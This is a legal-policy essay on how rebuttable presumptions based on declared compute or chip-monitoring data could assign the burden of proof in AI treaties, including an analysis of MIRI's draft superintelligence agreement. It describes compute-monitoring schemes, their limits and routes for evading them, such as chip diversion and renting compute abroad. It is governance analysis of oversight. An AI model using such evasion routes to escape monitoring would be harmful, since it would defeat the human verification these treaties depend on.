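# Rebuttable presumptions triggered by declared compute or chip-monitoring data in AI treaties

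## Training compute, monitored chips and the ordinary rule of proof

A rebuttable presumption in an AI treaty would decide which state loses a dispute when nobody can establish what a set of computers was doing. No existing treaty limits AI computation, but several proposed agreements would limit the size of the AI models that states may allow anyone to train. Ordinarily, a state that accused another of breaking such a limit would have to prove the breach. With a presumption, it would have to prove only something easier to observe, such as a computation above a set amount or monitored chips running without a declaration. The breach would then count as proved unless the accused state showed otherwise.

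### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. The computer feeds the model examples or tasks, measures its errors, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s, the number of steps per second, measures a chip's speed.

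The NVIDIA H100, a common yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number formats usual for training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a figure on this scale that triggers a legal consequence when exceeded.

People who draft compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because capability is hard to establish and becomes apparent only once the model exists. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, observes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove those properties to anyone else.

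*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. The paper ranks compute above every other available metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It also calls compute an imperfect proxy, suitable as a first filter that leads to notification and testing, and warns against using it alone to decide what measures a model requires. A treaty that presumed a breach from a compute figure would give the figure more weight than the paper recommends, and how much more would depend on how realistic the chance of rebuttal was.

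### Counting and watching chips

The case for monitoring is that large training runs need large amounts of specialised hardware. Chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw power, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. A monitoring scheme could therefore start with a small number of factories and large data centres.

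States would supply the first layer of information themselves through declarations, which are formal reports to a treaty body on their chips, facilities or training runs. A declaration would cover the number, speed and location of a state's chips and the large runs its developers plan. The board sketches one version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power check that notification before granting access. At first, this would apply only to large runs.

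A monitoring body would compare the declarations with what it could observe. The board describes power meters that detect tampering and devices that record the traffic between chips. Both could report remotely on energy use and communication over time, but not on what the chips were computing. In the example of the ten thousand chips, a monitor might establish that they drew close to full power for 100 days and exchanged a great deal of data. It could then multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time to get an upper limit on the computation done. The same readings might come from training a model, simulating the climate, or inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

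Experts disagree widely about chip-use verification, the methods for finding out what kind of work particular chips are doing. The board collected estimates for building verification into the hardware. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. In the meantime, the board would begin with self-reporting and with audit trails that cryptography makes hard to falsify. It also notes that smugglers could evade such a scheme by diverting chips before installation, and that a developer could do so by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

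### Diplomacy in late 2026

No treaty obliges any state to make such declarations. In September 2026, Koh and Walton cited technology executives' warnings in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* and called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The United States and China agreed to something far more modest that month.

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their summit in Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the presidents set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. The presidents also agreed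 on a communication channel for AI incidents and promised a further exchange by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November date, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

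Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps and no public information on who would staff the channel.

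It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate event. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue there to share testing methods and create the alert channel. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and news coverage in the following days mentioned no separate session. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the fact sheet in September.

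Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that will work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

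*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States and China still openly disagree over chips, which a compute treaty would have to count. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, chip manufacturing will become less concentrated, which will make chips harder to count. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced so far limits training or requires either state to declare its chips.

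### Who has to prove what

If a compute treaty existed and one party accused another of exceeding its threshold, inconclusive evidence would mean that the party with the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact, lost. International courts start from an old maxim, *onus probandi incumbit actori*, under which whoever asserts a fact must prove it.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied the maxim in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), in which Argentina complained about pulp mills on a river that the two countries share. Argentina argued that their 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach and so reversed the burden of proof, or at least placed it equally on both sides. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden, and that the treaty had none. The court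 began from the ordinary rule. A presumption written into an AI treaty would be such an explicit provision, which is one reason its proponents want it in the text.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The first is to produce enough evidence that the other side has to respond, and this duty can pass back and forth during a case. The second is to persuade the tribunal by the end of the case, and it normally stays with the party that made the claim.

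For example, State A might present satellite images and power records of an undeclared data centre. If State B stays silent, A may well win. If B produces business records suggesting that the building hosted a search engine, A has to produce more evidence. If the tribunal still cannot tell what happened after considering all the evidence, A loses, because A has the duty to persuade throughout the case.

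The best-known account of how the duty to answer shifts between parties is *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), a decision of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. In July 1995 the United States restricted imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India, relying on a temporary safeguard clause in a textiles agreement. India won before a panel but appealed, partly because the panel had said that India had to make out a case first. India argued that the safeguard clause was an exception to normal trade rules, so the state relying on it should have to justify its use.

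The Appellate Body rejected this. It could not see how any judicial system could work if "the mere assertion of a claim might amount to proof". The party asserting a claim or a defence must support it with evidence. If that evidence is enough to raise a presumption that the claim is true, the burden shifts, and the other party will fail unless it brings enough evidence to rebut the presumption. Lawyers call evidence of this strength a prima facie case. India had made one and the United States could not rebut it, so the finding against the United States stood. The Appellate Body said only that the amount of evidence needed for a prima facie case would vary with the measure, the provision and the case.

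The tribunal partly accepted India's argument about exceptions. It agreed that some clauses, such as the general exceptions in the main trade agreement, are affirmative defences, which the state invoking them must prove. The textile safeguard was different because it was part of a negotiated balance of rights and obligations. An AI treaty that banned large training runs "except" for certain civilian purposes could raise the same dispute. The parties could argue over whether the exception was a defence for the accused state to prove or part of the prohibition, in which case the accuser would have to show that it did not apply.

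The decision also left it unclear whether the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade shifts. The United States had argued that the panel placed only the duty to produce evidence on India and assigned the duty to persuade to nobody. John Barceló criticised the tribunal's vocabulary in an essay quoted at length in the blog post *Barcelo on Burdens* (2008). He feared that one panel might demand overwhelming proof before it found a prima facie case, while another might accept a weak case and then make the respondent carry the whole burden. He would drop the terms "prima facie case" and "presumption" and say that the complainant must persuade on its claim throughout, and the respondent on its defences. If drafters copied the WTO wording into a compute treaty, an accused state could not tell whether it had to offer a credible alternative explanation or convince the tribunal of it.

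### Standards of proof

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as proved. In common-law countries, a supplier suing over an unpaid bill must show that the customer more likely than not owes the money, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In civil-law countries, the judge usually has to be personally convinced of the fact, with no set degree of probability.

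The ICJ has no single standard of proof. In a Lund University thesis on the court's practice, Amanda Bills finds that it asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations, such as genocide, but "sufficient" evidence in other disputes, such as a claim that a factory has polluted a shared river. She attributes this flexibility mainly to the court's sensitivity to the interests of the states that appear before it.

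The standard of proof can decide a case. If a tribunal thinks it 70 per cent likely that a training run crossed the threshold, the accuser wins under a more-likely-than-not standard but loses if the tribunal requires conclusive proof. No court has ruled on whether secretly training a prohibited model is a grave charge in the ICJ's sense. A treaty that relied on a presumption would need to specify the standard of proof both for the fact that triggers the presumption and for rebutting it.

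### Who holds the evidence

The ordinary rule is tolerable when both sides can obtain the facts. Argentina could sample the river from its own bank, and India could read the reasons the United States gave for its restriction. An accuser in a compute dispute would have little comparable access. Direct evidence would come from the logs showing which job ran on which chips, the code, the training data, the finished model and the engineers who built it, and the accused state would control nearly all of these. The accuser would have power readings, purchase records, satellite images and perhaps a whistleblower. Apart from the whistleblower's account, this evidence would show only that the state had the capacity to break the rule and that its chips were busy, so an accuser could prove all of it and still lose.

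A state's refusal to open its records would also prove little. The logs that would clear an innocent state might expose its military work or its companies' secrets, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre can be strategically sensitive. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, may help. It lets two parties run code that both have inspected on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. The board doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount. The board also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together, though these would help only with work that a state agreed to run there. For all other work, some evidence will be missing, and the ordinary rule counts this against the accuser even though the accused state is the one that could supply it.

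## What a rebuttable presumption is and what it is not

A rebuttable presumption has three parts: a basic fact, which the accuser must still prove; a presumed fact, which the tribunal must then accept without direct proof; and a rebuttal, with which the other side can defeat the presumption. Broadfoot's *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* gives the example of a missing person. If someone proves that a person has been absent from home for five successive years, an Arizona court must treat that person as dead unless someone shows that they were alive during that time.

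A compute treaty could work the same way. Suppose a treaty prohibits general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can write, program and reason across many subjects. Under the treaty, any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP counts as general-purpose unless the state responsible shows otherwise. A state's weather agency then declares a forecasting model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what 1,000 H100 chips perform in 87 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. A neighbouring state suspects that the project is a cover for building a general-purpose model and files a complaint. The basic fact is the amount of computation, which the neighbour can prove from the declaration. The presumed fact is that the model is general-purpose.

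*Presumptions in argument* (Godden and Siegel, 2011) lists four ways to defeat a presumption. The agency could dispute the basic fact, for instance by showing that a clerical error had made the figure ten times too high. It could challenge the rule, although a tribunal set up under the treaty would be unlikely to entertain that argument. It could argue that the rule does not apply, perhaps because the treaty exempts weather forecasting. Or it could contest the presumed fact by showing that the model can only predict wind and rain. Only this last route involves a reversed burden, because the other three prevent the presumption from arising. A trade tribunal might reverse the burden for exemptions too, since the WTO Appellate Body makes a state prove any affirmative defence it invokes.

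### Acting on a fact without believing it

In "On Presumption" (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit explained how it can be reasonable to treat something as true when nobody has proved it. She wrote a presumption as pres(P, Q), meaning that fact P raises the presumption that Q. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) quotes the accompanying rule. Anyone bound by it who knows P must proceed as if Q were true until they have sufficient reason to believe Q is false. The rule governs what people do, and Ullmann-Margalit adds, in a passage that Godden and Siegel quote, that it "neither requires nor entitles one to believe" the presumed claim.

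The law on simultaneous deaths shows what she meant. When two people die in the same accident and an inheritance depends on who died first, courts may presume they died at the same moment. This is unlikely to be true, but the court has to divide the estate and has no better way.

According to Broadfoot, the American evidence scholar Edmund Morgan gave four reasons for creating presumptions. One was procedural convenience of this kind. Another was probability. Courts presume that a properly posted letter arrived because nearly all such letters do. The third was social policy, which partly explains the presumption that a child born during a marriage is a child of that marriage. The fourth was access to evidence. If several carriers handle a parcel and it arrives damaged, the customer cannot know who damaged it, so the law presumes the last carrier did and leaves that carrier to produce evidence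 that it took care.

The main justification for a compute presumption would be that the accused state has better access to the evidence, because it holds the logs and the model. Probability would justify the presumption only if most runs above the threshold produced prohibited models.

Ullmann-Margalit's distinction also limits what a ruling would mean. If the weather agency failed to rebut the presumption, the tribunal could order the state to shut the model down, but it would have no grounds for announcing that the agency had built a general-purpose model. Other governments might well take the order to mean that it had.

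### Thayer and Morgan

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about how much a rebuttal must achieve. James B. Thayer, a Harvard law professor, proposed in 1898 that a presumption should shift only the duty to produce evidence. Once the opposing party produces evidence against the presumed fact, the presumption vanishes, and the party that made the claim must persuade the court in the ordinary way. Morgan thought this "bursting bubble" theory made presumptions far too easy to defeat. He first wanted judges to weigh each presumption according to the reasons behind it, but conceded that this was impractical during a trial, so he proposed that a presumption should also shift the duty to persuade.

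Suppose the weather agency submits a technical description of its model and testimony from its chief scientist, but withholds part of the training data, which came from military satellites. The tribunal considers it equally likely that the model is or is not general-purpose. The agency wins under Thayer's rule, because its evidence removed the presumption and the neighbour then failed to persuade the tribunal. It loses under Morgan's rule, which required the agency to do the persuading.

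*McIver v. Schwartz*, a Rhode Island case that Broadfoot discusses, shows how little evidence might be needed to destroy a presumption under Thayer's rule. An employee driving the defendant's car damaged the plaintiff's property, which raised a presumption that the employee was driving with permission and on the employer's business. Only the defendant testified to the contrary, and neither the judge nor the jury believed him. The jury found for the plaintiff. The defendant argued that the verdict could not stand because his testimony, even if disbelieved, had destroyed the presumption, and the plaintiff had no other evidence on the point. A state accused under a compute treaty could make the same argument based on one official's implausible statement.

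The US Congress had to choose between these theories when it enacted Rule 301 of the *Rules of Evidence* in 1975. The Supreme Court had submitted a draft that followed Morgan. The House of Representatives thought this gave presumptions too much force and Thayer's theory too little, so it proposed treating the presumption itself as evidence for the jury to weigh. The Senate committee objected that presumptions are "ways of dealing with evidence" and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. The version Congress passed shifts only the duty to produce evidence. According to a practitioner's chapter, *Federal Rule 301*, courts and commentators regard this as essentially Thayer's view, but they require more than a bare denial to rebut a presumption. The evidence must be enough for a reasonable jury to find that the presumed fact is false.

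Morgan's approach still survives in American law because Rule 301 does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise. In *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), shareholders invoked a presumption that investors rely on a share price that reflects a company's public statements. The US Supreme Court held that Goldman had to persuade the court that its alleged misstatements had not affected the price. The Supreme Court reasoned that defendants would defeat the presumption in almost every case if they could return the burden to the shareholders by producing any competent evidence. Three of the nine justices dissented on this point. The majority's reasoning applies readily to a compute treaty, because almost any government could produce some evidence that its model was harmless.

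The court added that the duty to persuade would decide the outcome only in the rare case where the evidence is perfectly balanced. That is true under the more-likely-than-not standard of American civil cases. Under a higher standard of proof, the choice between Thayer and Morgan matters much more often.

Let b be the tribunal's final estimate of the probability of a breach, and let s be the probability that the party with the burden must exceed. If the accuser has the burden, it wins when b is greater than s. If the accused state has the burden, it wins only when 1 − b is greater than s. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden whenever b lies between 1 − s and s. When s is 50 per cent, this range is a single point. When s is 75 per cent, it runs from 25 to 75 per cent. A state that the tribunal considers 70 per cent likely to be innocent then wins under Thayer's rule, which leaves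 the burden on the accuser, and loses under Morgan's, which shifts it to the accused.

Tribunals seldom express standards of proof as percentages, but the ICJ's requirement of conclusive proof for grave charges suggests a standard well above 50 per cent. A treaty that adopted Morgan's rule without setting a lower standard for rebuttal could therefore find against states that were probably innocent.

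### Inference and the Corfu Channel case

A tribunal can also infer an unknown fact from a known one without any presumption. The legal theorist Aguiló Regla distinguishes what "is presumable", a conclusion people draw from facts, from what "must be presumed", a conclusion a legal rule imposes. The tribunal may draw the first kind of conclusion if it finds the evidence convincing, and the duty to persuade stays with the same party.

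The ICJ drew this distinction in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), its judgment on a dispute in which one state controlled most of the evidence. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. By Britain's count, 44 officers and men died and 42 were injured. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines but offered no evidence, and focused on arguing that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at the port of Sibenik. The court held that a charge this serious required more certainty than his account provided.

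Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court refused to presume this from Albania's control over its waters, which neither made Albania responsible on its face nor shifted the burden of proof. But the court held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Exclusive control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, so the court allowed such a state to rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. The inferences must still leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

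Britain met that test. Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946 and had fired towards British cruisers. After the explosions it protested about British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers spent at least two hours in the area. The experts also took a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout point on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

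An accuser in a compute dispute could use the same approach even if the treaty contained no presumption, but it would have a harder time than Britain did. The facts in the Corfu Channel case all pointed to one conclusion, whereas a busy data centre could have several innocent explanations. The court's freer use of inference would help the accuser only if other evidence, such as engineers' messages or a suspicious purchase of training data, ruled out those explanations.

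### SALT II and the irrebuttable counting rule

A rule that no evidence can defeat is the opposite extreme from an optional inference. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), known as SALT II, contained one for missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which can send several warheads to different targets. The treaty limited the number of launchers for such missiles. Satellites could photograph a launcher but not count the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed that if either side had developed and tested a launcher for a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type would count towards the limit, except those used for tests and training. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they adopted such counting rules specifically to make verification possible.

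The rule mattered most at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In 1976 Fred Iklé told US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, in a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, that the fields had 180 launchers of a type associated with the MIRVed SS-19. US intelligence believed that some held SS-11s, which had no MIRVs, but it had no hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators said that most of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs and wanted to treat the two fields as a special case. The final text counted every launcher at both fields toward the MIRV total. Even if the Soviet Union had opened each silo to inspectors and proved its account correct, the total would have stayed the same.

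SALT II treated bombers more flexibly. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type did not count as a heavy bomber if it had visible differences showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job, and the other side could verify those differences with its own satellites and sensors. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft such differences within six months of the treaty entering into force. This is close to a rebuttable presumption, but a state could rebut it only by changing the hardware, not with documents or testimony.

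A state did not break SALT II merely because one of its launchers counted as MIRVed. The launcher counted toward a limit, so a wrong classification used up part of the state's quota. (The US Senate never voted on the treaty, although both governments said they would observe it, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.) A compute treaty could likewise allow each state a few general-purpose models and count the weather model as one of them. If the treaty allowed none, the same counting rule would put the state in breach, even if it could prove what the model did.

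### Bans, approvals and licences

The weather agency would be no better off under a flat ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The computation itself would be the offence, so the agency would have no presumed fact to dispute. Jeremy Bentham called this kind of offence evidentiary. Schauer and Zeckhauser explain in *Regulation by generalization* that such laws prohibit an activity because it probably indicates a wrong. They note that courts and theorists have distrusted this approach since Bentham's time.

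The notes to Rule 301 discuss *United States v. Romano* (1965), a US Supreme Court case that depended on the difference between a ban and a presumption. A statute had allowed juries to convict people of possessing an illegal still because they were present where it operated. The court accepted that Congress might have the power to make presence a crime. But Congress had made possession the crime, and the court held that the constitution did not allow a jury to infer possession from presence alone. International law has no equivalent constitutional rule, but treaty drafters face the same choice between a ban and a presumption. If they object to any run above 10^24 FLOP, a ban is more honest. If they object only to certain models, a presumption fits better, provided that a state with a harmless model can realistically rebut it.

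Under a prior-approval rule, the offence is acting without permission. Albania relied on such a rule in a counterclaim in the Corfu Channel case. It argued that foreign warships needed authorisation to pass through its waters, and that the British squadron had broken the law by sailing without it. It argued separately that the passage had not been innocent. The court rejected the claim, but under the rule Albania proposed, the missing permission would have been enough to establish a violation, whatever the ships were doing. Similarly, an agency that trained a model without approval could not defend itself by proving that the model only forecast the weather.

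The "presumption of denial" that US officials use in licensing some exports of sensitive technology is a policy for using discretion before an export takes place, whereas a rebuttable presumption settles a disputed fact, usually after the event. The official starts from the position that the licence should be refused, and the applicant has to give reasons for an exception. Nobody presumes that the applicant has done anything wrong, and a refusal is not a finding against them.

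### The weather agency's case compared

The table covers a case in which the treaty allows no general-purpose models, everyone accepts the declared figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the evidence on whether the model is general-purpose is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is "more likely than not".

| Rule | What the neighbour must prove | What the agency must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption, Thayer | The run exceeded 10^24 FLOP; once the agency answers, that the model is general-purpose | Produce credible evidence that it is not | Agency wins |
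| Rebuttable presumption, Morgan | The run exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Persuade the tribunal that the model is not general-purpose | Neighbour wins |
| Flat ban | The run exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Nothing it proves about the model helps | Neighbour wins |
| Prior approval | The run exceeded 10^24 FLOP and had no approval | Show an approval, if it has one | Neighbour wins unless the agency had approval |
| Licensing with presumed denial | Nothing at the application stage | Persuade the licensing body before training | No licence, but no breach unless the agency trains anyway |
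| Optional inference | The model is general-purpose; the FLOP figure is one piece of evidence | Nothing, though silence is risky | Agency wins |
| Irrebuttable counting rule | The run exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Nothing it proves about the model helps | Neighbour wins |

Thayer's presumption and the optional inference give the same result here, but they would differ if the agency refused to answer. Under Thayer's rule, the tribunal would then have to find against the agency. Under the optional inference, it could still decide that a large forecasting model was a plausible use of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and dismiss the complaint.

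The agency's honesty also made the neighbour's task much easier. If the agency had trained the model in secret, the neighbour would have had to establish how much computation it used from power readings and estimated chip numbers. If that evidence had fitted 3 × 10^24 FLOP and half the permitted amount equally well, the neighbour could not have shown that the run crossed the threshold, and neither version of the presumption would have arisen.

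## What the draft AI agreements presume

Under a draft agreement from November 2025, the weather agency would violate an outright ban if it trained its model without permission. The other parties would also have to assume that the agency had been trying to build an AI capable of destroying humanity, and no clause lets the agency's state rebut that assumption.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a pact between the United States and China that other states could join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with present methods. They accept that neither government is yet worried enough to sign. The draft has fifteen articles with notes on precedents, and several of the articles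 decide in advance who loses when the facts are unclear.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits are legal if the state reports them first, opens the code and data to review, and gets written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would receive the reports and could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities.

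The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States must put any larger cluster of AI chips in a facility that they declare to the agency and open to inspection. They have 120 days to do this and submit a register of the chips, which they must then update at least every 90 days. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a run that needed approval, but would struggle to do a banned one.

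These limits are low. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the level at which training would be banned. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at that level would cost around a million dollars. The drafters did not consider even the largest models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. They also expected the computation needed for a given capability to keep falling by a factor of about three each year until an agreement took effect.

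### The assumed aim of an unauthorised run

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under paragraph 2(a) of that article, AI development that the agency has not explicitly authorised and that violates the training limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

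The missing authorisation and the violation are the basic facts, and the aim is the presumed fact. For the weather agency's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an accuser would need to show only the declared figure and the absence of a permit. The run would breach Article IV whatever its purpose, because it exceeded the limit. The assumption adds the aim of developing superintelligence, and with it a breach of Article I, which forbids states even to seek to develop it.

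There is a reasonable case for presuming intent, because developers' intentions are much harder to prove than their electricity use. A company found conducting a very large training run can always say it only wanted a better chatbot. Scher and colleagues also worry that someone could create a superintelligence by accident, in which case waiting for proof of intent would be fatal.

However, the assumption is weak as a statement of probability. The drafters themselves estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none was superintelligent. The assumption would have been fair to some of those developers, since many AI companies say they want to surpass humans at every cognitive task. It would also become more accurate once an agreement was in force, because a state that hid a large run would be more likely to have a dangerous purpose.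 But the clause also covers open runs, such as one by a weather agency that publishes its plans, fails to get a permit and trains anyway.

Article II has no phrase such as "unless the Party shows otherwise". The clause is among the definitions and begins "For the purposes of this Agreement", which suggests a fixed rule like SALT II's missile count. Someone defending the agency could argue that "assumed" is weaker than "deemed", and that a fair decision-maker would consider contrary evidence before attributing such a purpose to weather forecasters. The drafters' notes on Article II do not discuss whether the assumption can be rebutted, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft omits the clause.

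The trigger is also partly unclear. "Limits" could mean only the two bans, or it could include the duty to get approval above 10^22 FLOP. On the wider reading, a university that used 16 H100s for two weeks without filing a report would count as having tried to build a superintelligence. The definition of AI makes this worse. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

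The clause is surprisingly narrow in another respect. A state that hides 10,000 chips breaches Article V, which covers the declaration of clusters, but the assumption depends on a breach of Article IV. The accuser would still have to show that somebody had used the chips for training above the limits. Training would be hardest to prove on undeclared hardware, and the draft offers no presumption to help the accuser prove it.

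### Force on credible evidence

The assumed aim matters most in Article XII, which authorises "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may take them when there is "credible evidence" that another state or a private actor is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities "aimed at" superintelligence in violation of the main articles. Because Article II(2)(a) assumes this aim when a run exceeds the limit without authorisation, evidence of such a run is enough, and the attacking state needs no separate evidence of the aim.

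The attacking state also does not have to prove the run itself, although it would under an ordinary presumption. Article XII requires only credible evidence, a term the draft does not define, whereas the ICJ has required conclusive proof of grave charges.

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a foreign data centre has exceeded 10^24 FLOP without permission. Suppose also that only one such run in 20 is a real attempt at superintelligence. The chance of a real attempt is then 2 per cent. Under the assumption that every such run is an attempt, the service's government could treat the chance as 40 per cent, and might well call that credible.

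Article XII limits what a state may do. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it may use force only as a last resort. Outside emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The statement need not disclose the evidence, so the accused state might not know what it has to answer.

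The rules for ending an action do not help an innocent state either. An action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. No rule ends an action upon a finding that the accusation was wrong, so a state whose model was harmless all along could only stop its work, surrender its chips or try to persuade the attacker.

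Article XII also applies to states outside the agreement, which would have had no reason to seek authorisation from a body they never joined. If the limits apply to them for this purpose, any run above 10^24 FLOP on their territory would satisfy the clause. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it can still face protective action afterwards.

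### Thirty-six hours and five days

Article XI, on disputes, comes closest to a rebuttal procedure. A state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide "clarification" within five days. If that does not resolve the concern, the first state may ask the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, to help settle it. The council can request more documents, hold closed technical sessions and consider an inspection.

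The weather agency's state could use those five days to correct a mistaken compute figure or produce a permit, either of which would remove a basic fact. It could also send the council its model and the model's forecasts. But Article XI does not specify whether evidence of purpose can defeat the assumption in Article II, or how convincing that evidence would have to be. If the assumption is a fixed rule, the forecasts are legally irrelevant. If it is rebuttable, the draft does not specify whether Thayer's rule or Morgan's applies.

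Five days is also very short. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for a response, but they suggest that even five may be too long given the pace of AI. The state could hand over records of the agency's training run within five days, but nobody could check them in that time by repeating the whole run on the same 1,000 chips, because it took 87 days.

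Article XII does not require a state to complete the Article XI procedure before using force. The drafters hope that the deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

An inspection might clear the agency more convincingly than documents could. Once the council approves a challenge inspection, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft does not expressly bar a state from requesting an inspection of its own site. But the council must approve inspections by consensus, so a single member could block one that would clear an accused state.

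### The US and Chinese vetoes

The council initially has two members, the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto the technical agency's decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding of violation that leads to sanctions almost certainly counts as one. The draft does not require an accused member to recuse itself, so either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of one of its own sites.

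In a dispute between the two powers, vetoes could keep the council from ruling even if it presumed everything Article II required, so the presumption might not help the accuser. Each power would then rely on its own intelligence service, as the draft explicitly provides, and on Article XII, which lets a state use force without a council finding.

The council reviews protective actions afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a state that carried out an attack can block a finding against itself. If the United States bombed a data centre that turned out to hold a weather model, the council could not find the strike unnecessary without American agreement.

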